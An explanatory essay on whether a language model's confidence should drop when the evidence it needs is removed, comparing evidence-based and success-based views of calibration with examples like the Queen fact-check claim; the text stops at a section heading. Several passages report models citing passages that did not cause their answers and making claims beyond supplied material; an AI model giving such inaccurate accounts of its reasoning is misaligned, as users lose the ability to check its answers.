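# Should a model's confidence fall when the evidence it needs is taken away?

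## Confidence, evidence and what it means to take evidence away

Many AI systems answer questions using material supplied with the question, such as a news article, a chest X-ray or a set of blood results. Most can also give a confidence, which is a number between 0 and 1 assigned either to the answer or to the chance of answering correctly. In evidence ablation, researchers remove some of the material, ask the same question again and compare the two numbers to find out what affects the confidence. The right value for the second number is disputed, and an example from automatic fact-checking shows why.

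In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave language models a claim and a set of numbered sentences. They asked for a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information) and the sentences that justified it. One claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, and sentence 1 supported it. The researchers then deleted sentence 1 and asked again. Models often keep their verdict after such a deletion, citing either another sentence that does not support the claim (sentence 7 in the Queen example) or nothing.

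The new citation doesn't support the verdict, but the verdict is true, and a model trained on a large part of the web has almost certainly seen text about Queen. Deleting the sentence removed the model's evidence in the text but barely changed its chance of being right. Should its confidence fall?

Deng and colleagues treat a verdict as a judgement on the evidence supplied, so confidence should fall when the supporting evidence is removed. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, want confidence to match the probability that the model will answer correctly, wherever the answer comes from. By that standard, confidence could stay high for Queen. A third view is that the confidence number matters less than whether the model answers or abstains (declines, or reports that the information is insufficient) and how often its answers are wrong.

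### What the input supplies and what the model already has

The Queen case is awkward because the model has two sources to draw on. Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can use without a supplied document. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes it as stored in the model's weights and contrasts it with contextual knowledge, which is supplied with the question. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models rely on memory for well-known facts and follow the supplied text when their internal confidence is low. Queen is a very famous rock band, so the model probably relies on memory here.

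With two sources, "enough evidence" can mean two things. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it by the question and the text alone, without reference to any model. The text is sufficient if it contains the information needed for a definite answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. By this standard, if no other sentence in the Queen passage gives the same facts as sentence 1, removing sentence 1 makes the passage insufficient. Sentence 1 is then the decisive evidence, meaning that nobody could answer from the input without it.

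Li and colleagues instead define sufficiency by a model's results. They use the term "evidence state" for a question plus the evidence the model can see. A state's success probability is how often a given model answers correctly from it, which they estimate by sampling and grading ten answers. The same state can therefore be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another. For example, the passage without sentence 1 may be sufficient for a model that learned about Queen in training.

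The two definitions differ widely in practice. Joren and colleagues found that leading 2024 models still answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the text was insufficient. Memory accounts for some of this but apparently not all, because models still gave some correct answers after the researchers set aside the questions a model could answer with no text. Partial evidence can evidently help a model reach a correct answer that the evidence does not establish.

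### Ways of obtaining a confidence

No single number inside a language model is its confidence. Researchers obtain one in roughly five ways.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. With a typical prompt, from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the experimenter shows the model the question and its own answer, asks for a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"), and divides the score by 100. This measure is called stated confidence, and it works with any model that returns text. Li and colleagues find it ambiguous, because a model that writes "80%" has also assigned some probability to writing "80%", and it is unclear which number to trust.

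Token-probability confidence avoids asking. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. One common formula, which appears in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), takes the geometric mean of these probabilities over the answer:

c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and its cube root is about 0.71. The weakness of both measures is that the same fact can be worded in many ways. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Probability is spread over such variants, so a low figure may reflect the choice of words rather than doubt about the fact.

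Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem with a measure they called P(True). The model first proposes an answer. It is then asked, in a second prompt, whether that answer is true or false, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to "True".

Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how often the answers match its original one. If 14 of 20 sampled answers match, the confidence is 0.7. But a model can make the same mistake every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew three extra answers to each of 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong, and on four of them all three extra answers repeated the error. Claude Sonnet 5 got eight wrong, and all three extra answers repeated the error on two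 of them.

The sufficiency probe is the method that deals most directly with missing evidence. The model judges whether the information it has is enough, and the probability of "yes" is taken as its confidence. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the probe comes after an answer, and the model judges whether the current information establishes that this answer is the only correct one. Li and colleagues put their probe before any answer. The model must choose between A, the information is sufficient "for you to answer the task correctly", and S, seek more information. Its confidence is the probability of A when A and S are the only options. For Queen, the first probe, taken literally, should get a "no" once sentence 1 is removed. The second could still get a "yes", because "for you" allows the model to count what it remembers.

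Each of these five is a family of methods. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 variants, 16 of which need a model's internal probabilities and so do not work with models that return only text. The methods are also not interchangeable. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia experiment, DeepSeek Flash was right 91% of the time. Its stated confidence tracked its accuracy to within about three points, but its P(True) averaged only 0.78. When the researchers kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning, the score moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4–9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A fall of 0.05 after an ablation is therefore no bigger than a change of phrasing can produce, and effects that small are hard to compare between studies that use different prompts.

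A reward model scores other models' outputs, for training or for choosing among candidate answers. Its score can be converted into a probability under certain assumptions, but the raw score is not a confidence. A reward model may also have to judge an answer without the document that the answer depends on.

### Calibration, the Brier score and AUROC

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose a model answers five questions with a document and gets four right, then answers the same five without the document and gets two right. Confidence of 80% with the document and 40% without it would be perfectly calibrated.

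Three measures recur in the literature. Expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At confidence 0.8, a right answer scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and a wrong one scores 0.8² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

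The ten answers above come out as follows under three different ways of assigning confidence.

| Confidence with document | Confidence without | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

The bottom row is badly underconfident, but its AUROC matches the top row's because halving every confidence score preserves their order. The middle row is more troubling because its constant confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, with six of the ten answers right, yet does not change with the document at all. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, calibration alone does not require confidence to change with the evidence. Evidence sensitivity, the degree to which confidence changes when the available evidence changes, therefore needs its own measures.

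Published figures need to be compared with care. Li and colleagues compute the Brier score against the success rate over ten sampled answers, while most studies use single outcomes. If a model reports confidence of 0.8 in a state where its success rate is 0.8, its Brier score is 0 by the first method but averages 0.16 by the second. Wrong answer keys also distort results. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that automatic scoring had marked wrong. After they corrected the errors and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek Flash's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%. Before the check, the right answers it had given with high confidence had looked like overconfidence.

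### Ways of taking evidence away

The Queen sentence was deleted. Deng and colleagues delete whatever sentences the model cites, ask again, delete whatever it cites next, and continue for four rounds. One round may not be enough, since a passage can hold a second sentence that settles the claim. Human annotations do not solve this, because the annotators of FEVER, the collection of claims and Wikipedia passages from which the Queen example comes, marked enough evidence to settle each claim but did not try to mark all of it.

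Deletion also shortens the text and shifts everything after the gap, which could itself affect the output. Masking hides the content but keeps the layout. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) masks the reasoning that a model writes before giving its confidence, so that the tokens keep their places in the sequence but nothing generated later can draw on them. Images are usually masked with a patch. In *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, Muhamath (2026) covered the object that a question was about with a grey rectangle, in steps from a quarter of the region to the whole of it, and blurred the region instead in a separate test. As a control, Muhamath placed a rectangle of the same size elsewhere in the picture. Fully masking the relevant object lowered accuracy by 28.2 points, compared with 0.6 for the control,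 so nearly all of the loss came from hiding the object.

Truncation removes text according to its position. Ren and colleagues showed models the opening 1%, 20%, 40% and so on of a patient's case, with the smallest portion being a single exchange or sentence. This resembles a real consultation, in which information arrives gradually, but the amount of text cut is a poor measure of how much evidence is lost. Joren and colleagues capped retrieved text at 10,000, 6,000 and 2,000 tokens and found that lowering the cap from 10,000 to 6,000 barely changed the share of questions with sufficient text.

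The last option is to replace the evidence with something irrelevant. Li and colleagues swap supporting paragraphs for distractors, which are related but unhelpful, so that the model always sees three paragraphs and cannot infer from their number what is missing. In dialogues, Zhang and colleagues replace a useful hint with an empty exchange in which the question is whether this is a valid hint and the reply is yes. Replacement controls for length, but the new text can itself affect the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites measurements on six language models in which adding a passage, relevant or not, made the models disregard an answer they had given correctly from memory in over 60% of cases. So a model might still get Queen right when sentence 1 is deleted but get it wrong when sentence 1 is replaced with a paragraph on medieval poetry.

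All of these methods can produce inputs unlike anything in a model's training data, so a change in the output may be due to the unfamiliar input rather than the missing evidence. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, tested this on BERT and RoBERTa, two older text classifiers. They removed the same words in five different ways, including deletion, a special mask token and replacement with a vector of zeros. Accuracy differed by as much as ten points between methods, although the information lost was identical. When they also trained models on inputs with words missing, the differences almost disappeared. It is uncertain how far this applies to current language models. The problem is probably mild for a paragraph that has lost one sentence, because it still reads like an ordinary paragraph,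 and worse for a photograph with a grey rectangle over its main subject, which looks much less ordinary.

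## The view that confidence should follow the evidence supplied

On the first view, a model should withdraw its answer or sharply lower its confidence when the evidence for that answer is removed, even if it could still answer from memory. Deng and colleagues apply a strict version of this view to fact-checking models, requiring them to change their verdict to "not enough information" as soon as the supporting sentences are gone.

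A model can lose some of its material and still have the evidence it needs. Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *EviBench*, asked models about products in shopping livestreams after removing some of the images, video, speech or text. If the video is gone but a photograph still shows long sleeves, the model can answer a question about the sleeves, and there is no reason for its confidence to fall. Of their 3,182 examples, 1,720 were like this.

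In *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (1955), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a probability that a hypothesis has relative to a body of evidence. If a hypothesis has probability 3/5 on some evidence, someone with that evidence and no other relevant knowledge should not bet on it at odds above 3 to 2. Someone who knows only that a die is a regular cube should give an ace a probability of 1/6, while someone who also knows that the die is loaded towards the ace should give it a higher one. Without that extra information, the second person should also give 1/6. On the first view, a model's confidence should work the same way, with the supplied material as the evidence.

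### Why tie confidence to the supplied evidence

The most practical reason is that people need to check answers. A reader who doubts the verdict on Queen can look at sentence 1. If the verdict came from the model's memory, the reader has nothing to check, and a citation attached anyway is worse than none. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how far such citations can be trusted. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a question and five passages, and required a citation for every sentence of the answer. Then they copied four words of the answer into a passage the model had not cited for it. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. After they added the four words to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger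 article was still there.

On three Wikipedia-based question sets, the citation moved in this way for 9–15% of the sentences tested. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test, had reported up to 57% with a much larger model. That figure counts only cases in which the planted words reappeared in the new answer, and Khan and Bhuyan found that those words usually reappear even when nobody plants them. The lower figures are therefore the safer guide, though they measure how easily a citation can be moved, which is not quite the same as how often an ordinary citation is wrong.

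Memory may also be out of date, or wrong from the start, as Deng and colleagues point out, and an answer doesn't show the reader how old a remembered fact is. But this is a weaker argument for ignoring memory than it seems, because some facts don't change. The place where Queen formed will stay the same, whereas a band's current drummer might not. A model that could distinguish these cases could give less confidence to the memories that go out of date. The argument is strong only where a model cannot distinguish them, and there a dated document deserves more confidence than an undated memory.

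Some decisions have to rest on the evidence in the record. Carnap's example was a juror who says that the defendant is very probably innocent, meaning probable given the evidence presented at the trial and general knowledge of people and the world. A juror with private information about the case might reach the right verdict, but neither side could challenge that information. Similar demands apply to a fact-checker who publishes a verdict with its sources, a doctor who must justify a treatment from test results, and reward models that score legal answers. Wallat and colleagues add that legal and medical documents are often hard to check, so misplaced trust in a citation can do serious damage. The need to rely on the record is the best argument for the view, because it would hold even if the model's memory were perfect.

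The last argument is that if a verdict survives the loss of the sentence cited for it, it was never based on that sentence. The dispositional account, one of several philosophical theories of what it takes to base a belief on a reason, supports this directly. As Bondy (2017) describes it in *Epistemic basing relation*, a belief is based on a reason if the believer would revise it or give it up on losing that reason. Similarly, Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and helped to cause it. Suppose a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds and cites a document that agrees. The citation is correct but unfaithful, although it looks the same on the page as a faithful one.

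A verdict that survives the deletion is weaker evidence than the argument assumes, though, because the model may have used the sentence without needing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre. Either the corner legs or the centre leg could hold the table up alone. A belief can have two such reasons, and on the causal account it is then based on both. If a model used sentence 1 and also remembered Queen, its verdict would survive the deletion even though the sentence had helped to produce it. To test whether the model used the sentence, researchers would need a case in which memory cannot help, such as a passage about an invented band.

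This does not rescue the verdict after the deletion, because the passage no longer supports it, whatever the model relied on before.

### Being right and being singled out by the evidence

Zhang and colleagues apply the view to a guessing game in which one model gives clues to a secret city and another guesses after each clue. After four clues, the guesser knows that the city is inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. The answer is Bogor, in Indonesia, but Chiang Mai and Vientiane also fit, so a model that guesses Bogor is right by luck. Zhang and colleagues hold that its confidence should stay low until later clues rule out the alternatives. They applied the same standard when building their data, ending a game only when the guesser had named the right city and reported that no other city fitted.

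Whether an answer is right and whether the evidence singles it out are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

| | Evidence singles out the answer | Evidence leaves other answers open |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Queen, with sentence 1 | Queen, without sentence 1; Bogor after four clues |
| **Answer is wrong** | An error copied accurately from a document | Chiang Mai after four clues |

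The bottom-left case is a drawback of this view. If sentence 1 wrongly gave Leeds as the place where Queen formed, confidence in Leeds based only on the supplied evidence would be high, even if the model could have used its memory to correct the error.

A model can be calibrated and still have low confidence in a lucky guess. If twenty cities fit the clues equally well, a guess will be right about one time in twenty, so a confidence of 0.05 matches both the evidence and the success rate. The two standards conflict when the model can draw on another source, as it can for Queen.

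The wording of the question also matters. Zhang and colleagues' sufficiency probe requires the information to "sufficiently entail" the proposed answer. Suppose the clues leave two cities, one nine times as likely as the other. The more likely city has a probability of 0.9, but the clues do not entail it, so the right reply is "no" and the confidence read from the probe should be near 0. Zhang and colleagues judge the probe by how closely its numbers match accuracy, so a model that answered it perfectly would look underconfident whenever the clues made an answer likely without proving it.

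Models can be good at finding the answer and poor at judging the evidence for it. In EviBench, the model best at picking the right response from four options did so 86.83% of the time, but it identified the state of the evidence correctly in only 38.50% of examples. This gap may exaggerate the problem, because Shan and colleagues use separate labels for evidence that is complete and evidence that has gaps but still suffices. A model that always gave the first label when the second was correct would lose 54% of the marks, even if it always judged correctly whether the question could be answered.

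### The objection that low confidence is a misreport

Suppose a model gives the Queen claim a confidence of 0.98 when asked normally, and 0.1 after someone deletes a sentence from a passage. The second figure appears to reflect feigned doubt rather than the model's actual confidence. In its published guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic says it wants Claude to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has".

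Carnap's account helps to explain why a confidence of 0.1, given without explanation, would mislead. He wrote that when a speaker gives a probability without naming the evidence, we should understand it as resting on all the relevant information the speaker has. He also held that a scientist's degree of belief should rest on the total relevant evidence available, a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* calls his "Requirement of Total Evidence". A user who saw only the 0.1 would reasonably conclude that the model had grounds to doubt whether Queen was British.

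The reply is that the number measures how far the passage supports the claim, which can differ from how likely the claim is. A value of 0.1 may be a good estimate of that support. The user has to know which of the two is meant, so the number needs a label such as "from this passage alone". Anthropic's guidance leaves room for this by allowing Claude to answer within a framework that is clear from context, for example by explaining the meaning of a tarot card without discussing whether tarot can predict anything.

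The reply works for the Queen example. Deng and colleagues instruct the model to verify the claim "strictly against the provided evidence", so "not enough information" correctly describes the passage and casts no doubt on the band's nationality. A system could also report that the passage does not establish the claim but that the claim is almost certainly true. Anthropic's guidance would favour adding the second part, since it gives Claude a weak duty to volunteer useful information.

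It is harder to say how low the model's confidence should be. If the remaining sentences still hint at the answer, perhaps by mentioning an early concert in London, the evidence-only figure would be well above zero. The figure also depends on the probabilities one starts from. In an example of Carnap's, the first three balls from an urn are black, white and black. The probability that the fourth is black is 1/2 on one choice of starting probabilities and 3/5 on another. The passage without sentence 1 therefore supports the verdict "not enough information" more firmly than it supports any particular number.

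The reply fails when the task permits background knowledge. Deng and colleagues' second prompt supplies no passage and tells the model to verify the claim "using general knowledge". A model that gave Queen low confidence here because it had no passage would be misreporting its confidence. A label would not help, because the user asked whether the claim was true.

Many tasks fall between these two prompts. One of the quiz questions in Zhang and colleagues' study asks for a surname. The first clue describes a musician who arranged excerpts from Stravinsky's *The Firebird*, and the last describes the saxophonist who recorded the album *Giant Steps*. The answer, Coltrane, appears in none of the clues, so a player has to combine them with knowledge of jazz. Yet the sufficiency probe starts "Based only on the information and hints provided above". Taken literally, this wording makes even the last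 clue insufficient. Carnap's juror, who may use general knowledge as well as the trial evidence, suggests a better rule. The label should specify which evidence counts and what background knowledge the model may use.

A labelled number is useful only if the model can keep the excluded knowledge out of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. Some were about events probably covered in the models' training data, and the rest were about later events. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If this had worked, the models would have forecast both groups about equally well, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier score. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, possibly because heavily reported events are harder to set aside. Queen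 is also heavily reported, so an evidence-only confidence in the Queen claim would probably be too high.

A comparison on questions from late 2024 suggests that the explanation is memory, rather than the later questions being harder. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended later than GPT-5.1's, scored 0.136 on them, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. The two did about equally well on events that neither had seen. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem, because under the instruction more than 98% of it didn't refer to later events, yet the forecasts were still too good.

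Some newer evidence suggests that models can respect such a boundary. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested models speaking as fictional characters who could not hear or understand part of a conversation, such as a sentence in Spanish. Eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, used the forbidden content in most replies, even though most of these models could correctly identify what the character perceived. Most of the six proprietary models kept to what the character could know. However, the content they held back was in the prompt, while for Queen a model would have to hold back something it learned in training, which may be harder.

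## The view that confidence should follow the chance of being right

The second view doesn't require a model to set its memory aside, which may be hard for it to do. When the model loses evidence, its confidence should fall by exactly as much as its chance of answering correctly. Suppose a model gets the Queen claim right 98% of the time both with and without sentence 1. Its confidence should stay at 0.98. If the passage were about an obscure local band, and deleting a sentence cut the model's success rate from 95% to 20%, its confidence should fall by 0.75.

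The main argument for this view is that people use confidence to make decisions. Li and colleagues give the example of a patient who has been tired for two months and seems iron deficient, although further blood tests might reveal coeliac disease. A doctor using a diagnostic model must decide whether to act on its answer or order those tests. That decision depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. Whether the model relied on the notes or on its training matters much less, unless the doctor has to justify the diagnosis from the record.

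Some philosophers defend a similar rule for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* compares beliefs to the readings of a thermometer, which we trust only as far as we think the thermometer is reliable. Schoenfield's *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (2015) discusses a pilot who calculates that the plane has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns that pilots at that altitude risk a lack of oxygen and get such calculations right only half the time. Many people think the pilot's confidence should drop to 0.5, even if the calculation was correct.

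### Evidence-state calibration

Li and colleagues turn the view into two conditions, which together they call evidence-state calibration. Both use the success probability p*(x), the chance that the model answers correctly in evidence state x. They keep the model's settings fixed and grade its answers against a reference, or "gold", answer. The model's confidence in the same state is c(x).

The calibration condition is the ordinary one, with success probability in place of accuracy:

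average of p*(x) over all states with c(x) = c is c

The sensitivity condition compares any two states, s and t, of the same problem:

c(t) − c(s) = p*(t) − p*(s)

In one of their medical cases, a two-day-old boy has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Given his history, an X-ray and a biopsy, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B named the disease in all ten sampled answers. Without the biopsy it did so in four, so on this view its confidence should fall by 0.6. When the model also had the results of a physical examination, removing them left it correct in all ten answers, so its confidence should not change. Confidence should rise if deleting a misleading document makes correct answers more common.

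### Why ordinary calibration is not enough

Suppose a model answers many problems, each once with the decisive evidence and once without it. Its chance of being right is 0.9 with the evidence and 0.1 without it, and it always gives a confidence of 0.5. It is right half the time overall, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is always 0.4 away from its real chance of being right, a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16.

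Li and colleagues prove that the mean squared error on any problem splits into two parts:

mean squared error = (mean confidence − mean success)² + ½ × mean squared change gap

The change gap for a pair of states is the change in confidence minus the change in success. The mean squared gap covers every ordered pair, including each state paired with itself. In the example, mean confidence and mean success are both 0.5, so the first part is zero. Between the two states, confidence changes by 0 and success by 0.8, so the squared gap is 0.64. Two of the four ordered pairs have this gap and the other two have none, so the mean is 0.32. Half of that is 0.16, which is the whole error, and all of it comes from ignoring the evidence.

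The proof defines the error in a state as the difference between confidence and success in that state. The mean of the squared errors equals the square of their mean plus their variance. The variance of any set of numbers is half the mean squared difference between pairs of them, and the difference between two errors is the change gap, so no constant confidence can reduce the variance. A model with a confidence of 0.3 or 0.7 in both states would still have the variance of 0.16, and its average confidence would also be wrong.

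A model with confidence 0.8 and 0 in the same two states would fail the calibration condition, because it succeeds 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. But its confidence changes by the right amount, and its squared error is only 0.01. Calibration also does not guarantee that the first part is zero. If a model always gets half the problems in a set right and always gets the other half wrong, a confidence of 0.5 throughout is calibrated, but it is off by 0.5 on every problem.

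Other classifiers can have the same weakness. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe a calibrated classifier that gives a group of people a 0.6 risk of cancer. Across the group, 60% have cancer, but the figure could be 100% in one subgroup and 20% in another. Grouping loss is the error that comes from giving one score to cases with different true probabilities, and *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the idea to language models. It is usually hard to measure because nobody knows the true probability for an individual case, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate only a lower bound. Li and colleagues can get closer because they can test a model on the same case ten times, which isn't possible with a patient.

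### How often models succeed without sufficient text

This view and the evidence-based one differ in practice only if models often answer correctly when the text is insufficient. Joren and colleagues measured how often this happens on three sets of questions: 452 from FreshQA, whose answers change over time, and 500 each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA, many of which require combining several facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each text, cut to 6,000 tokens, was sufficient. Its judgements matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. The models then answered the questions given the text, and a language model marked each response as correct, wrong or an abstention.

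The table gives the percentage of correct responses when the text was sufficient and when it was not.

| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

If GPT-4o had given near-zero confidence whenever a MuSiQue text was insufficient, its confidence would have been about 60 points below its success rate. But the two figures in each cell come from different questions, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of removing text from a given question.

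Some of these successes need little knowledge, since a guess at a yes/no question is right half the time. Others depend on both the text and the model's memory. One question asks which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The text lists the actresses but not their sitcom roles, so a model has to recall the role.

The success rate depends heavily on the questions. On the 115 human-labelled cases, which Joren and colleagues chose for their difficulty, five models correctly answered only 8–23% of the questions with insufficient text.

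Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without documents to 52% with them, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. The success-based view recommends some of this decrease. Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA, where a model has good reason to abstain without documents but can usually answer with them.

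But abstention also fell when the documents didn't contain enough information to answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that any added text raises a model's confidence, although they infer this from the answers and did not measure confidence itself.

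The prompt may partly explain why models make claims that their evidence doesn't support. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), two models received reference material that covered only some parts of each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to stay within the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

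A model that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would throw away many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict which answers would be wrong. This raised accuracy on the answered questions by up to about ten points over using confidence alone, though the label added nothing for Gemma on MuSiQue. So someone who rejects sufficiency as the standard for confidence can still use it to help predict whether an answer will be right.

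### The same evidence, different models

One objection to this view is that the chance of being right depends on the model as well as the evidence. On Li and colleagues' MedQA cases, which come from medical licensing questions, average success across the evidence states was 0.44 for the smallest model and 0.71 for the largest. Models also differ in how much they can answer from memory. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 25.0% of a set of MuSiQue questions correctly with no text, compared with 13.1% for GPT-4o-mini. Two models could therefore correctly report very different confidence on the same evidence, and the right figure could change with a software update.

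On this view, confidence should follow the particular model's chance of being right, because someone deciding whether to trust an answer is relying on that model. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a precedent in information theory. It defines the information in an input as the amount by which the input reduces the uncertainty of a given family of models. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of translating an English sentence into French. Encrypting the sentence destroys none of its information, but a model that cannot decrypt it can no longer use it to produce the translation.

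Difficulty likewise depends on who is attempting the problem. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, recorded before the models began to answer mathematics problems. Some classifiers predicted how hard each problem was for students, and others predicted how well the model itself would do. The second group predicted the model's failures better.

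Their results also show that a confidence of this kind needs to specify the model's settings as well as the model. When GPT-OSS-20B moved from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of the predictions fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible classifier recovered most of the lost AUROC. Li and colleagues ran their models with extended reasoning switched off, so their success rates might not hold for the same models with it on.

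### Estimating success without the answers

Computing a success rate requires knowing which answers are correct, and a user who knew that would not need the model. Li and colleagues' method, SuffiCE, therefore uses gold answers only to set training targets. It trains a model to predict its success from the evidence state alone, so users don't need gold answers. Testing calibration also requires gold answers. Joren and colleagues' sufficiency label never requires them, which is an advantage for the evidence-based view.

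Ten sampled answers also give only a rough estimate of the success probability that a model's confidence should match. If the true probability is 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.16, so an apparent fall from 0.6 to 0.4 in a single case could easily be chance. This error matters less in averages over hundreds of states.

The more serious difficulty arises in a new field that has no gold answers. When Li and colleagues trained a model on one medical dataset and tested it on another, it still ranked the cases better than the untrained model, but its overall confidence stayed close to the success rate on the training data, so a model trained on mostly easy cases was too confident on harder ones.

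Signals that need no answer key are a poor substitute for checking answers against one. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 questions that depended on a missing definition. Disagreement between repeated answers, the spread of votes across the options and stated confidence each separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only about 0.62. When the missing definition gave a common word a new meaning, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

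### Memorised answers, lucky guesses and bad reasoning

A success rate gives full credit to a memorised answer. *LastingBench* (2025) found that leading models scored as high as 0.41 on HotpotQA with the supporting text removed, and takes this as a sign that they had memorised parts of the test. The models could also have used ordinary knowledge, because HotpotQA asks about facts on Wikipedia. A memorised answer is still correct, so a user who only wants the answer loses nothing. But success on a memorised test overstates success on new questions, so a model trained to match its confidence to that success rate would be overconfident outside the test. Measuring success on new questions would correct the estimate, and confidence could still be judged against the chance of being right.

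Guesses are harder for this view to handle. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), models answered prompts that left out a necessary value. Each prompt had two hidden versions, one in which the model's answer was right and one in which it was wrong. Of 21 unsupported answers, 11 were right by accident and 10 were wrong. If a model always gives the same answer to such a prompt, Li and colleagues' formula assigns a success probability of 1 in one version and 0 in the other. The input is the same in both versions, so no confidence based on it can match both probabilities. The best available figure is the average, 0.5, which is also what the evidence supports, as with a guess among equally likely cities.

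Another objection to the philosophical version of the view is that it is too lenient on bad reasoning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anton reasons correctly from his evidence, while Ana reasons incorrectly from the same evidence and reaches the opposite conclusion. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. If confidence should match expected reliability, it is equally rational for each to have 0.6 confidence in their own conclusion, whatever the evidence supports. Schoenfield objects that this makes rationality "too cheap".

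A model has the same fault as Ana if it misreads most contracts and gives a confidence of 0.3 because it is right 30% of the time. The objection is less damaging for a language model, because we can measure its accuracy separately, which would reveal the misreading. A user who sees the 0.3 is right not to rely on the answer, but a lawyer would have to check the text separately to learn whether the contract supports that answer.

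## The view that the decision to answer matters more than the number

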